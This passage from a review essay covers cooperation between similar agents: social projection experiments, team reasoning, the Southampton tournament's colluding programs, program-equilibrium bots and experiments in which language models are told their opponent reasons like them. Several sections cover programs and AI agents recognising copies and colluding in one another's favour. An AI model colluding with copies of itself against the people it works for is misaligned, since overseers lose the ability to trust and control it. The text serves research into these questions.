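Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone concluded that only projection fitted the results of all three studies. Busemeyer and Pothos agree that projection best predicted the participants' advice and their judgments of how rational and how moral the imaginary player was.

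Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone assumed that, under orthodox game theory, cooperators should always switch and defectors should always stay. Critics replied that this is wrong when both players' moves change. Suppose a player has cooperated and thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner has too. Staying earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. After a double switch, the partner would defect with probability 0.8, and the player would average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A causal reasoner with these beliefs would therefore also stay. By the same arithmetic, a defector who is more than 75% sure that the partner has defected should switch.

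The studies are therefore good evidence that people expect others to have made the same choice they did. But in the version where both moves change, the player controls the partner's final move, so people can do what the projection theory prescribes without any evidential reasoning. The prescription also doesn't explain why anyone would cooperate in the first place.

### Beliefs that follow the choice

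People may project because they have already chosen. Someone who has just defected may want to believe that others would have done the same. In that case, the belief results from the choice and cannot explain it.

In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen studied a game in which this problem is easier to see. At least one of two players has to volunteer to make a sacrifice for both to benefit, so a player who expects the other to volunteer should not volunteer. In studies with over 1,000 participants, people tended to expect others to choose as they did. If expectations had guided choices, volunteers would mostly have expected their partners not to volunteer, so either people's choices shaped their expectations or something else shaped both.

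*Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis* (Toma and Woltin, 2012) describes experiments in which people projected more of their own traits onto a partner when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In other studies, people projected onto a partner only when their joint task was likely to succeed and they believed that their own traits would be responsible for the success. Toma and Woltin conclude that projection can be both a reasonable way to predict others and a way to feel good about oneself.

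Another problem for projection is that partners' moves are not correlated across many pairs, because experimenters usually pair strangers who choose separately. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone accept this, but argue that the correlation that matters is in the player's expectations before choosing, when the player does not yet know what they or anyone else will do. Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, adds that players know they will probably choose what most others choose. Their choice is therefore evidence about other people even though it does not affect them.

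But two players can be likely to make the same move even when their choices are independent. If 70% of people cooperate, two people picked at random will make the same move 58% of the time. A player who knew the 70% figure would learn nothing about their partner's choice from their own, so Krueger's argument works only if players are unsure how common cooperation is.

People report beliefs close to those such players should hold. According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi, cooperators put the chance that others will cooperate at between 0.6 and 0.7, and defectors give the same range for the chance that others will defect. These beliefs imply a dependence of 0.2 to 0.4, a range that includes the 1/3 in Neal's model for a player who starts with no information.

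With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a dependence in this range is too low to justify cooperating. The figures also compare cooperators with defectors, but an evidential reasoner needs to hold both conditional beliefs at once.

A larger benefit would lower the threshold. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* cites the theory's correct prediction that cooperation varies with the payoffs as evidence for the theory. But the threshold is the same if people cooperate because they care about their partner, so this prediction does not distinguish the two explanations.

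### Evidential equilibrium

Dhami and al-Nowaihi base a theory of games on social projection. Each player has a social projection function, which gives the player's beliefs about the others' moves for each move the player might make. In an evidential equilibrium, every player makes the move that is best given those beliefs. If the beliefs are also correct, the equilibrium is called consistent. For causal reasoners, whose beliefs don't vary with their own move, a consistent evidential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

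Suppose two players are each certain that the other will choose as they do. Both cooperate, and the equilibrium is consistent because both beliefs are correct. If one of them instead faces a causal reasoner, the projecting player cooperates and earns 0 because the other defects. This is still an evidential equilibrium, since each player did what was best given their beliefs, but it is not consistent because the projecting player's belief was wrong.

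Even in a consistent equilibrium, two players who cooperate learn only that they were right to expect cooperation if they cooperated. Their expectation of defection if they defected, which made cooperating worthwhile, is never tested.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi think a mixture of evidential and causal reasoners best explains the experimental results, partly because they think other explanations fail. One alternative is that people cooperate because they dislike earning more than others. *Evidential Equilibria*, the later version of their paper, finds that with the usual payoffs, such a person would cooperate with a cooperator only if being ahead by one unit bothered them at least as much as losing 0.67 units. In one set of earlier estimates, 90% of people were at 0.60 or below.

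This calculation underestimates the rival explanation, a dislike of inequality. It assumes that players compare themselves with the whole population, half of whom earn the same as they do, which halves the discomfort of being ahead. If players compare themselves only with their partner, the threshold falls to one third. In newer estimates that the paper also cites, 40% of people are at 0.60, above this threshold, so they would cooperate with anyone they expected to cooperate. A dislike of inequality could then explain a lot of cooperation without any dependence.

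### Team reasoning

Team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, is the main rival to evidential reasoning as an account of shared identity. Amadae and Lempert (2015), in *The long-term viability of team reasoning*, explain that a team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" She works out the best combination of moves for the team and plays her part in it. If the team wants the highest total payoff, two members in a Prisoner's Dilemma should both cooperate, as the tribal altruists do in Han and colleagues' model.

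Bacharach argued that people reason this way when they identify with the other player. Members of a tribe would therefore cooperate with each other but reason as individuals when dealing with outsiders. They could cooperate without taking their own choice as evidence of their partner's.

Team reasoning resembles caring about the partner, but the two differ in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone chooses Hi. Yet a player who cares about both payoffs has a reason to choose Hi only if the partner will choose it too, and the partner has the same problem. A team reasoner sees that the best combination is for both to choose Hi, so they choose Hi.

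Krueger replies that evidential reasoning also solves Hi-Lo. If the partner will match the player's choice with probability *p*, choosing Hi earns 2*p* on average and choosing Lo earns *p*, so Hi is better whenever *p* is above zero. He makes the same objection to experiments by Colman, Pulford and Rose, who gave people five games with three options each. Most people chose the option that was best for the pair instead of the one game theory predicts, but people who expect others to choose as they do would have made the same choice. Krueger also considers team reasoning a return to the old idea that groups have minds of their own.

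Amadae and Lempert ask whether team reasoners could survive among people who exploit them. In their model, random pairs play either a Prisoner's Dilemma, where team reasoners do worse than individual reasoners, or a version of Hi-Lo, where team reasoners coordinate better. In one example, where individual reasoners choose Hi only half the time, a population of team reasoners can keep them out if more than half of all games are Hi-Lo. Team reasoning could therefore persist without assortment, as a habit that helps in one kind of game and hurts in the other. However, the model has no tribes, and its team reasoners cooperate with everyone.

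### Felt closeness in coordination games

*Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) tested whether people who identify with a partner are more likely to reason as a team. Participants won the points on a card only if their partner chose the same one. With cards worth 10, 10, 10 and 9, and no way to tell the tens apart, two players who both pick a ten will match only a third of the time, for an average of 3.3 points each. If both pick the nine, they get 9 each, so the nine is the best choice for the pair.

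The first study involved 632 students online. Thom and colleagues tried to make half of them identify with their partner. These students counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text, had a partner with the same nationality and political preference, and shared a die roll that could triple both players' winnings. The other students counted words such as "they", learned nothing special about their partner and had separate die rolls.

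The manipulation did not have the expected effect. But students who felt closer to their partner, as measured by their choice among pairs of overlapping circles, made slightly more of the choices that follow from team reasoning. The correlation was 0.18, so differences in closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation in these choices.

In the second study, people came to a laboratory with a friend and played either with that friend or with a stranger. Feeling close to the partner was again associated with team reasoning among strangers, but not among friends. An analysis of their choices classified 46.4% of strangers but only 20.6% of friends as team reasoners. Friends' choices instead followed what they expected their partner to do. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends used their knowledge of each other to predict the partner's choice. If so, being close to someone may make both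 team reasoning and evidential reasoning less necessary.

Evidential reasoning could also explain the correlation among strangers. A player who expects the partner to use the same approach would prefer a likely 9 points to a one-in-three chance of 10, and people expect this more of those who seem close to them. Reciprocity is a poor explanation because nobody makes a sacrifice in this game, so there is no favour to return.

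### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could combine Shafir and Tversky's method with a second set of payoffs to distinguish evidential reasoning, team reasoning and expected reciprocity. In the second game, a lone defector would earn 3, two cooperators 2 each, two defectors 1.75 each and a lone cooperator 1.5. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But once the partner has cooperated, cooperating too lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by only 0.5, so defecting produces the higher total, 4.5 instead of 4.

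| Reasoning | Usual payoffs, partner's move unknown | Usual payoffs, partner has cooperated | New payoffs, partner has cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Cooperate if dependence is above 1/2 | Defect | Defect |
| Team | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reciprocity | Cooperate if cooperation seems likely | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Each player would face either a member of their own group or an outsider. If shared identity works through perceived dependence, players should favour their group only when they don't know the partner's move. If it works through team reasoning, they should also favour members who have already cooperated, but not under the new payoffs. The experimenter would also need to ask players for both conditional beliefs before they choose. A player who cares about members' payoffs could look like a team reasoner in this table, so some players should learn that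 their partner has defected. Players who care enough would still cooperate, whereas a team reasoner might defect because they no longer regard the partner as part of the team.

Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Shafir and Tversky compared the choices people made when they knew the other player's move with those they made when they didn't, but did not use groups. Yamagishi and his colleagues used groups and varied what the partner knew, but not whether the player knew the partner's move. It is unclear whether anyone has combined these methods and also asked players for both conditional beliefs before they chose.

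## Programs that recognise their own kind

Nobody can measure exactly how alike two people's reasoning is, but a programmer can give two players the same program and check that the copies match. If the program is deterministic and both copies receive the same input, they will make the same move, so the dependence between their choices is 1. The program still needs a way to detect whether its partner is a copy, and its owner needs a reason to want it to cooperate with copies.

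### The Southampton entries

In 2004, researchers recreated the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod had run about twenty years earlier, both of which tit-for-tat had won. Each program played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program, with about 200 rounds per game and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This time, entrants could submit more than one program, and a group from the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs, in four teams of 28. The group describes its entry in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007).

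The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection. Similar codes had evolved in DeDeo and Miller's simulation, but the Southampton programmers chose theirs. Two ordinary members that recognized each other cooperated for the rest of the game. If a member recognized its team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points per round and the member earned nothing. Members always defected against outsiders, while the winning leader played tit-for-tat against them.

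Slany and Kienreich, two rival entrants, report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Southampton took the top three places in the league without noise.

| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection | 100,611 |
| 5 | Slany and Kienreich's version of tit-for-tat | 100,604 |

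The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution beat tit-for-tat. But many of its programs finished at the bottom of the table, as Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported for Wired. (Grossman put the number of Southampton programs at 60, but the team's own paper and its rivals' count both give 112.)

The sacrifices lowered the team's total score. When a member let its leader exploit it, the two earned 5 points between them per round, instead of the 6 they would have earned by both cooperating. Members also lost points by defecting against outsiders. Constant defection against an opponent that retaliates earns about 1 point per round, whereas cooperation would have earned 3.

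Slany and Kienreich worked out when this kind of hostility benefits a group. Suppose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, while outsiders cooperate with anyone who reciprocates. Both members and outsiders then score 3 points against their own kind and 1 against the other, so members do better only if they make up more than half of the population. Southampton's entries just passed that mark, but Slany and Kienreich were not sure that all 112 worked as one group. If the four teams' programs did not recognize each other, each program's group made up only about an eighth of the field.

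CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a post on a Princeton University blog, concluded from press accounts that the average Southampton program scored less than tit-for-tat. A team of tit-for-tat programs would not have needed a code to recognise each other, because they cooperate with each other anyway. Defecting against outsiders lowered other entrants' scores without raising the team's own, so it helped Southampton only because the tournament rewarded rank.

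Recognition is more valuable when moves sometimes go wrong. In a noisy tournament, each move has a chance, typically one in ten, of being switched to its opposite. Two tit-for-tat programs then punish each other for accidents, but team-mates that have recognised each other can ignore the accidents. Rogers and colleagues tested a leader and four members against 18 other strategies with this much noise. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round and the members 2.29, while the best outsider averaged 2.22 and tit-for-tat 2.10. In this test, the members gained more from each other than they gave up to the leader.

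Noise also makes recognition harder. Outsiders are less likely to play a longer code by accident, but noise is more likely to corrupt it. With three-move codes, programs correctly identified outsiders 75% of the time and recognised each other 53% of the time. Rogers and colleagues then used a 15-move code from communications engineering that still works after three wrong moves, and the two figures rose to 94% and 89%.

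The team also had protections against impostors. Members kept checking that a supposed teammate was cooperating, and defected if it stopped. Leaders had a separate code, because an outsider that imitated a leader could exploit every member. Each pair of programs met only once, so an outsider had little chance to learn that code.

It can be hard to tell whether programs are working as a team. In a 2005 league that allowed only one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs of giving up their own points to help the winner. But the same two programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had no arrangement with them. The researchers also proved, for a simplified definition of collusion, that no general procedure can decide from two programs' source code whether they collude.

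The Southampton programs all had the same owners, who wanted one program to come first and did not care how the others placed. The tournament therefore shows that programs can recognise each other through their moves alone, but not that it makes sense for programs with different owners to cooperate.

### A tribe of one text

Suppose two people with competing interests each submit a program to play a single round, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. One possible program is "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect."

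If both people submit this program, each earns 2 with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If one person submits a different program, the other person's program defects and the one who switched earns at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Other writers had described the same program as early as 1984, and researchers now call it CliqueBot.

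A causal decision theorist can accept this argument. The person who submits a program affects what the other program does, because the other program reads it. Lewis's prisoners differ because neither can see how the other decides.

CliqueBot uses its entire program text as a group label and cooperates only with programs whose text is identical. A defector can copy an ordinary tag and still defect, but it can't copy CliqueBot's text without also copying the rule for choosing a move. This rules out impostors as long as the program a player shows is the one that runs.

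But this tribe includes only exact copies of the program. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the two programs defect against each other. Two companies that wrote the same rule in different words would also earn 1 each, like two tribes that cooperate only with their own members.

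Many other outcomes also become stable when programs can read each other. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to minimise their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and so are pairs that split the gains from cooperation very unequally. Two owners who both want to cooperate might therefore submit programs that require different terms.

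### Proof instead of matching

A program can cooperate with more partners if it examines what their source code implies instead of comparing the code word for word. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

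DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, each program's choice therefore depends on what it can prove about the other's. If the programs can search for long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why both programs cooperate. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, the statement is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' texts, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

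Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs with such a limit.

Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when the other program will too. A player who faces it can therefore earn at most 2, so two copies are in equilibrium. Two programs of this kind can also cooperate when their texts differ, as long as each can prove that the other will cooperate. In effect, DupocBot's in-group is every program that it can prove will cooperate with it, whoever wrote that program. This includes programs that cooperate with everyone, although DupocBot would earn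 3 by defecting against them.

A program can also choose its move by simulating its partner. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the simulated move. The outright cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average before one cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. A player who always defects against this program earns an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, well below the 2 from mutual cooperation.

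All of these programs need access to the other program in full. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that have only partial information about their partners, such as which family of models they belong to. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information about the other program increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread.

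A sign of shared origin can support cooperation between selfish owners only if that sign would probably change when the partner's policy became less cooperative. Suppose a program's only information about its partner is that both run on the same model. If the partner's owner can instruct the model to defect without changing that information, the owner gains by doing so.

### One number for likeness

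*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies how much cooperation is possible if each program sees only one number, measuring how different the two programs are. Two people each submit a policy, a rule for choosing a move based on this number. A mediator might supply the number, or the programs might be able to see that they came from the same code. Oesterheld and colleagues call this game a difference meta-game.

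In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold. Each policy receives a difference score, which is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the score is no greater than its threshold, and otherwise it defects. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

The next table shows what happens if one player keeps a threshold of 1 and the other submits a lower one. The last column uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating gives the partner 3 instead of 2.

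| Player's threshold | Player cooperates | Partner cooperates | Player earns, usual payoffs | Player earns, larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A player who lowers the threshold to 0.75 cooperates 50 percentage points less often, and the partner cooperates 25 points less often. The partner's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's, so the dependence is 1/2, which is the break-even point for the usual payoffs. The player therefore earns 2 with any threshold from 0.5 to 1. With the larger benefit, the break-even point is 1/3, so lowering the threshold always reduces the player's payoff.

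The random error helps by preventing players from making themselves just different enough to defect while still looking similar enough for their partners to cooperate. Without it, a player could submit a threshold of 0.4 against a partner with a threshold of 1. Both policies would receive a difference of 0.6, so the player would defect, the partner would cooperate, and the player would earn 3. Without the error, only a threshold of zero sustains cooperation, which means cooperating only with an exact match, as CliqueBot does.

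The main theorem covers games in general. For any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. A single number can therefore support every cooperative outcome that full access to the source code can.

However, the proof constructs a special measure for each outcome. The measure is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise, so it need not match any ordinary idea of likeness. With the usual payoffs, for example, one such measure supports an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. The first player averages 1.33 and the second 2.33.

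A second theorem rules out such lopsided results for more natural measures. It applies to symmetric games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed cost and benefit. The measure must treat both players alike, give its lowest values to copies and reveal little about policies that are very different. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Roughly, this is because a player who was earning less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's policy.

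### Training networks to use the number

An equilibrium can exist without a learning program ever finding it, so Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating required a network to approximate one mathematical function, and defecting required it to approximate another. Each network scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other, and each received a noisy measure of how different the two were.

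All 26 runs started from random networks and ended in roughly mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network benefits from cooperating with similar partners only if its partner already does the same. Otherwise, defecting is always better, so neither network benefits from being the first to cooperate in this way.

Oesterheld and colleagues then added a pretraining stage in which each network learned to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference between them and their opponent was small and to defect when it was large. When the pretrained networks then learned against each other, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

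The networks cooperated almost fully just after pretraining, but less once they started learning from each other. Pretraining may also teach networks to tell copies from random networks without teaching them to spot a well-trained opponent that would exploit them. In these experiments, ordinary learning methods preserved some cooperation based on likeness, but only after the researchers had taught the networks to cooperate with copies.

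### Agents that predict themselves

In difference meta-games, the owners choose policies before the programs play. This avoids the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because an owner's choice of policy causally affects what the other program sees. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that choose their own moves and learn from experience how similar they are to others, without a difference score or access to source code.

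A standard learning agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, but it treats its own decision-making as outside that environment. An embedded Bayesian agent uses one model to predict everything, including its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe containing the agent, the other agents and how they all learn. Its own intended action can therefore be evidence about what the others will do.

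Suppose such an agent thinks there is a probability *s* that its partner runs the same program and will make the same move. If the partner runs a different program, the agent thinks it will cooperate half the time, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore expects its partner to cooperate with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 if the agent cooperates, and (1 − *s*)/2 if the agent defects. The dependence is the difference between these probabilities, *s*, and with the usual payoffs the agent cooperates if *s* is above 1/2.

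The agent can also learn *s* from experience. Suppose *s* starts at 0.2 and the agent then sees its partner make the same move as itself three times in a row. This was certain to happen if the partner runs the same program, but had a one in eight chance otherwise. *s* therefore rises to 2/3, and the agent now has an evidential reason to cooperate in a single further round. One mismatch would reduce *s* to zero.

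Meulemans and colleagues suggest that agents might be alike in this way because they share an origin, as AI systems built on the same base model do, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to the same task. In either case, an embedded agent can treat its own deliberation as evidence about other agents that deliberate similarly. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this makes it rational to cooperate with an exact copy, though a causal decision theorist would still defect.

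Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium, building partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, agents respond to the actual similarities between them. The researchers prove that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among the hypotheses the agents consider.

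The subjective version allows agents to hold false beliefs. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round because it believes its partner is a copy of itself, but the partner would cooperate whatever the agent did. Everything the agent sees fits its belief, so it may never discover that it could have earned 3 by defecting. Dhami and al-Nowaihi's evidential equilibria have the same weakness.

It is also hard to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, because that universe contains other agents with hypotheses about the first agent and its hypotheses about them. Meulemans and colleagues solve this for an idealized agent that considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones a higher probability. A universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so this agent starts out expecting others to be somewhat similar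 to itself. But the similarity it expects may be too weak to justify cooperating, and no real computer could consider every computable universe.

### Whether trained systems would have a credible signal

Proofs about these programs assume that the signal of likeness is accurate and that both sides can rely on it, but companies have reasons to keep their models' weights and instructions private. A useful measure of likeness would have to compare how the agents will make the particular decision they face, and it would have to change whenever an owner changed that decision. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that agents could also cooperate if they knew only that they had been trained in similar ways, but leave this for future work.

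An accurate signal also does not guarantee that a trained system will respond to it. The Southampton programs cooperated with their own kind because their programmers wrote that rule, and the neural networks did so only after special pretraining. Language models learn mainly from human writing, which contains arguments both for cooperating with a copy and for defecting against one, so researchers have to test how they respond to such a signal.

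## Language models told that the other player is like them

### How models play without the signal

Researchers test language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma by describing the game in a prompt and recording the model's choice. To find out whether likeness to the other player affects that choice, they first need to know what the model chooses when the prompt does not mention likeness.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, one of them in two settings, on the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and on three other social dilemmas. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points. The recent models nearly always defected, in most cases 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

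Earlier studies had linked defection to the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. But Gemini 3 Flash also defected with its reasoning switched off, and so did a small Qwen model that is not a reasoning model. The written reasoning mentioned trust or the total payoff in only a few answers, all from Gemini.

A model that follows the instruction to maximize its own points has good reason to defect, so this baseline does not show that the models are selfish by disposition. The baseline is useful because the models almost never cooperate in it. If a model starts cooperating once the prompt says the other player is like it, that statement is probably the cause.

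The same models cooperated much more when the rules gave them a selfish reason to. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.07 across the four dilemmas in single games. They averaged 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 when they could let a mediator choose for them, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. The score fell to 0.02 in single games, because users stopped choosing GPT-4o, but rose above 0.99 with any of the three rule changes.

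### Nine models and a percentage

Kundu and colleagues told nine models playing the single game that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They explained in the prompt that this figure described how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that each agent was independently maximizing its own points and that both could see the figure. Each model answered ten times at each level.

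This wording took several attempts. The first version told the model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. In some answers, the model took this to mean a general resemblance in style or values. In others, it took the percentage as a chance that the two answers were correlated, or a chance that both came from the same distribution. These interpretations justify different moves, so the researchers revised the prompt until, in most answers, the model treated similarity as a fact about decision-making.

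| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Moved abruptly from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then fell back to 0% |
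| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every level and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a stated similarity between 60% and 80%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. However, Gemini, Grok and Qwen showed some cooperation when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so mentioning similarity was enough to affect their choices.

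Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of argument. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level of similarity. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Care for the partner is therefore unlikely to explain the cooperation, and reciprocity cannot explain it because the game was played only once. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced a decision, but here it fits the pattern of choices well.

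GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes used likeness as an argument for defecting. At 100% similarity, their reasoning was that defecting is the dominant move, an identical reasoner would notice this too, and so both would defect. The friend of Hofstadter's who predicted the other players' choices from his own inclination reasoned similarly. At 80%, Haiku sometimes cooperated after calculating an expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Haiku may have stopped cooperating above 80% because the argument from dominance seems more natural when the two players are nearly identical.

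### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept to describe the models that responded to the score. Suppose both players follow the same strategy. If one player switches to a different strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability *s*, the similarity, and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by switching.

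If both players defect, each earns 1. A player who switches to cooperating earns 2 if the other switches too and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*s*. Mutual defection is therefore stable only if *s* is at most 1/2. If both players cooperate, each earns 2. A player who switches to defecting earns 1 if the other switches too and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2*s*. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable only if *s* is at least 1/2.

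The general threshold is the cost divided by the benefit, as it is with dependence. When *s* is 0, similarity equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium. When *s* is 1, the players must use whichever strategy is best if everyone follows it, as superrational players do. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values in between, but the Prisoner's Dilemma always has one.

This concept takes the score as given, whereas in the theory of difference signals, owners choose policies that determine the score. Causal decision theorists would reject it as advice, so Kundu and colleagues offer it as a description of how language models behave and leave open whether a rational player should do the same.

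The equilibrium predicts a switch from defecting to cooperating at 50%. The tested levels were ten points apart, so 60% was the first at which cooperating was strictly better, and the six models completed their switch at that level or slightly above it. At exactly 50%, Kimi noted in one answer that the two moves were tied and cooperated. In another, it also noted the tie but defected because defecting has the higher minimum payoff.

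Different readings of the percentage could explain some of the later switches. In most answers, the model assumed that a partner who did not reason like it would defect. In a few, it assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of what the model did, which makes defecting much more attractive.

| Stated similarity | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns if an unlike partner defects | Defecting earns if an unlike partner does the opposite |
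|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The threshold is 50% on the usual reading and 75% on the other, which is also the match rate Lewis's formula gives for these payoffs. Haiku used the second reading when it compared 1.6 with 1.4. A stated similarity of 60% can therefore mean a dependence of 0.6 or only 0.2.

The models' responses to changed payoffs are better evidence that they were calculating. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the predicted threshold, and it barely affected the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues also raised the benefit of cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell to 20% and then to about 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. A model that merely associated the word "similar" with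 cooperation would not be expected to change its switching point. More reasoning also brought Gemini's choices closer to the theory, with a sharp switch near 50% at the highest reasoning setting.

Other changes affected the models in ways the theory does not predict. Telling a model that its partner is 30% different should have the same effect as telling it that the partner is 70% similar. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini responded in much the same way to both wordings. When told how different the partner was, rather than how similar, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Gemma cooperated only if the stated difference was zero, and Haiku always defected.

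Adding a third player reduced cooperation even more. Each player could contribute one unit to a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally among all three. A contributor lost half a unit and gave half a unit to each of the others. If each of the others would match the player's choice with probability *s*, a contributor gains an extra *s* on average from them and loses 1/2, so the threshold is still 1/2. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity. Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

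Kundu and colleagues suggest that models estimate a lower chance of success with two partners than with one. If each partner matches half the time, both match only a quarter of the time. But a contributor does not need both to match, since each extra contribution is worth half a unit whatever the third player does. The models were therefore more cautious than the payoffs justify. This matters because many deployed systems involve more than two agents.

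### Scores with nothing behind them

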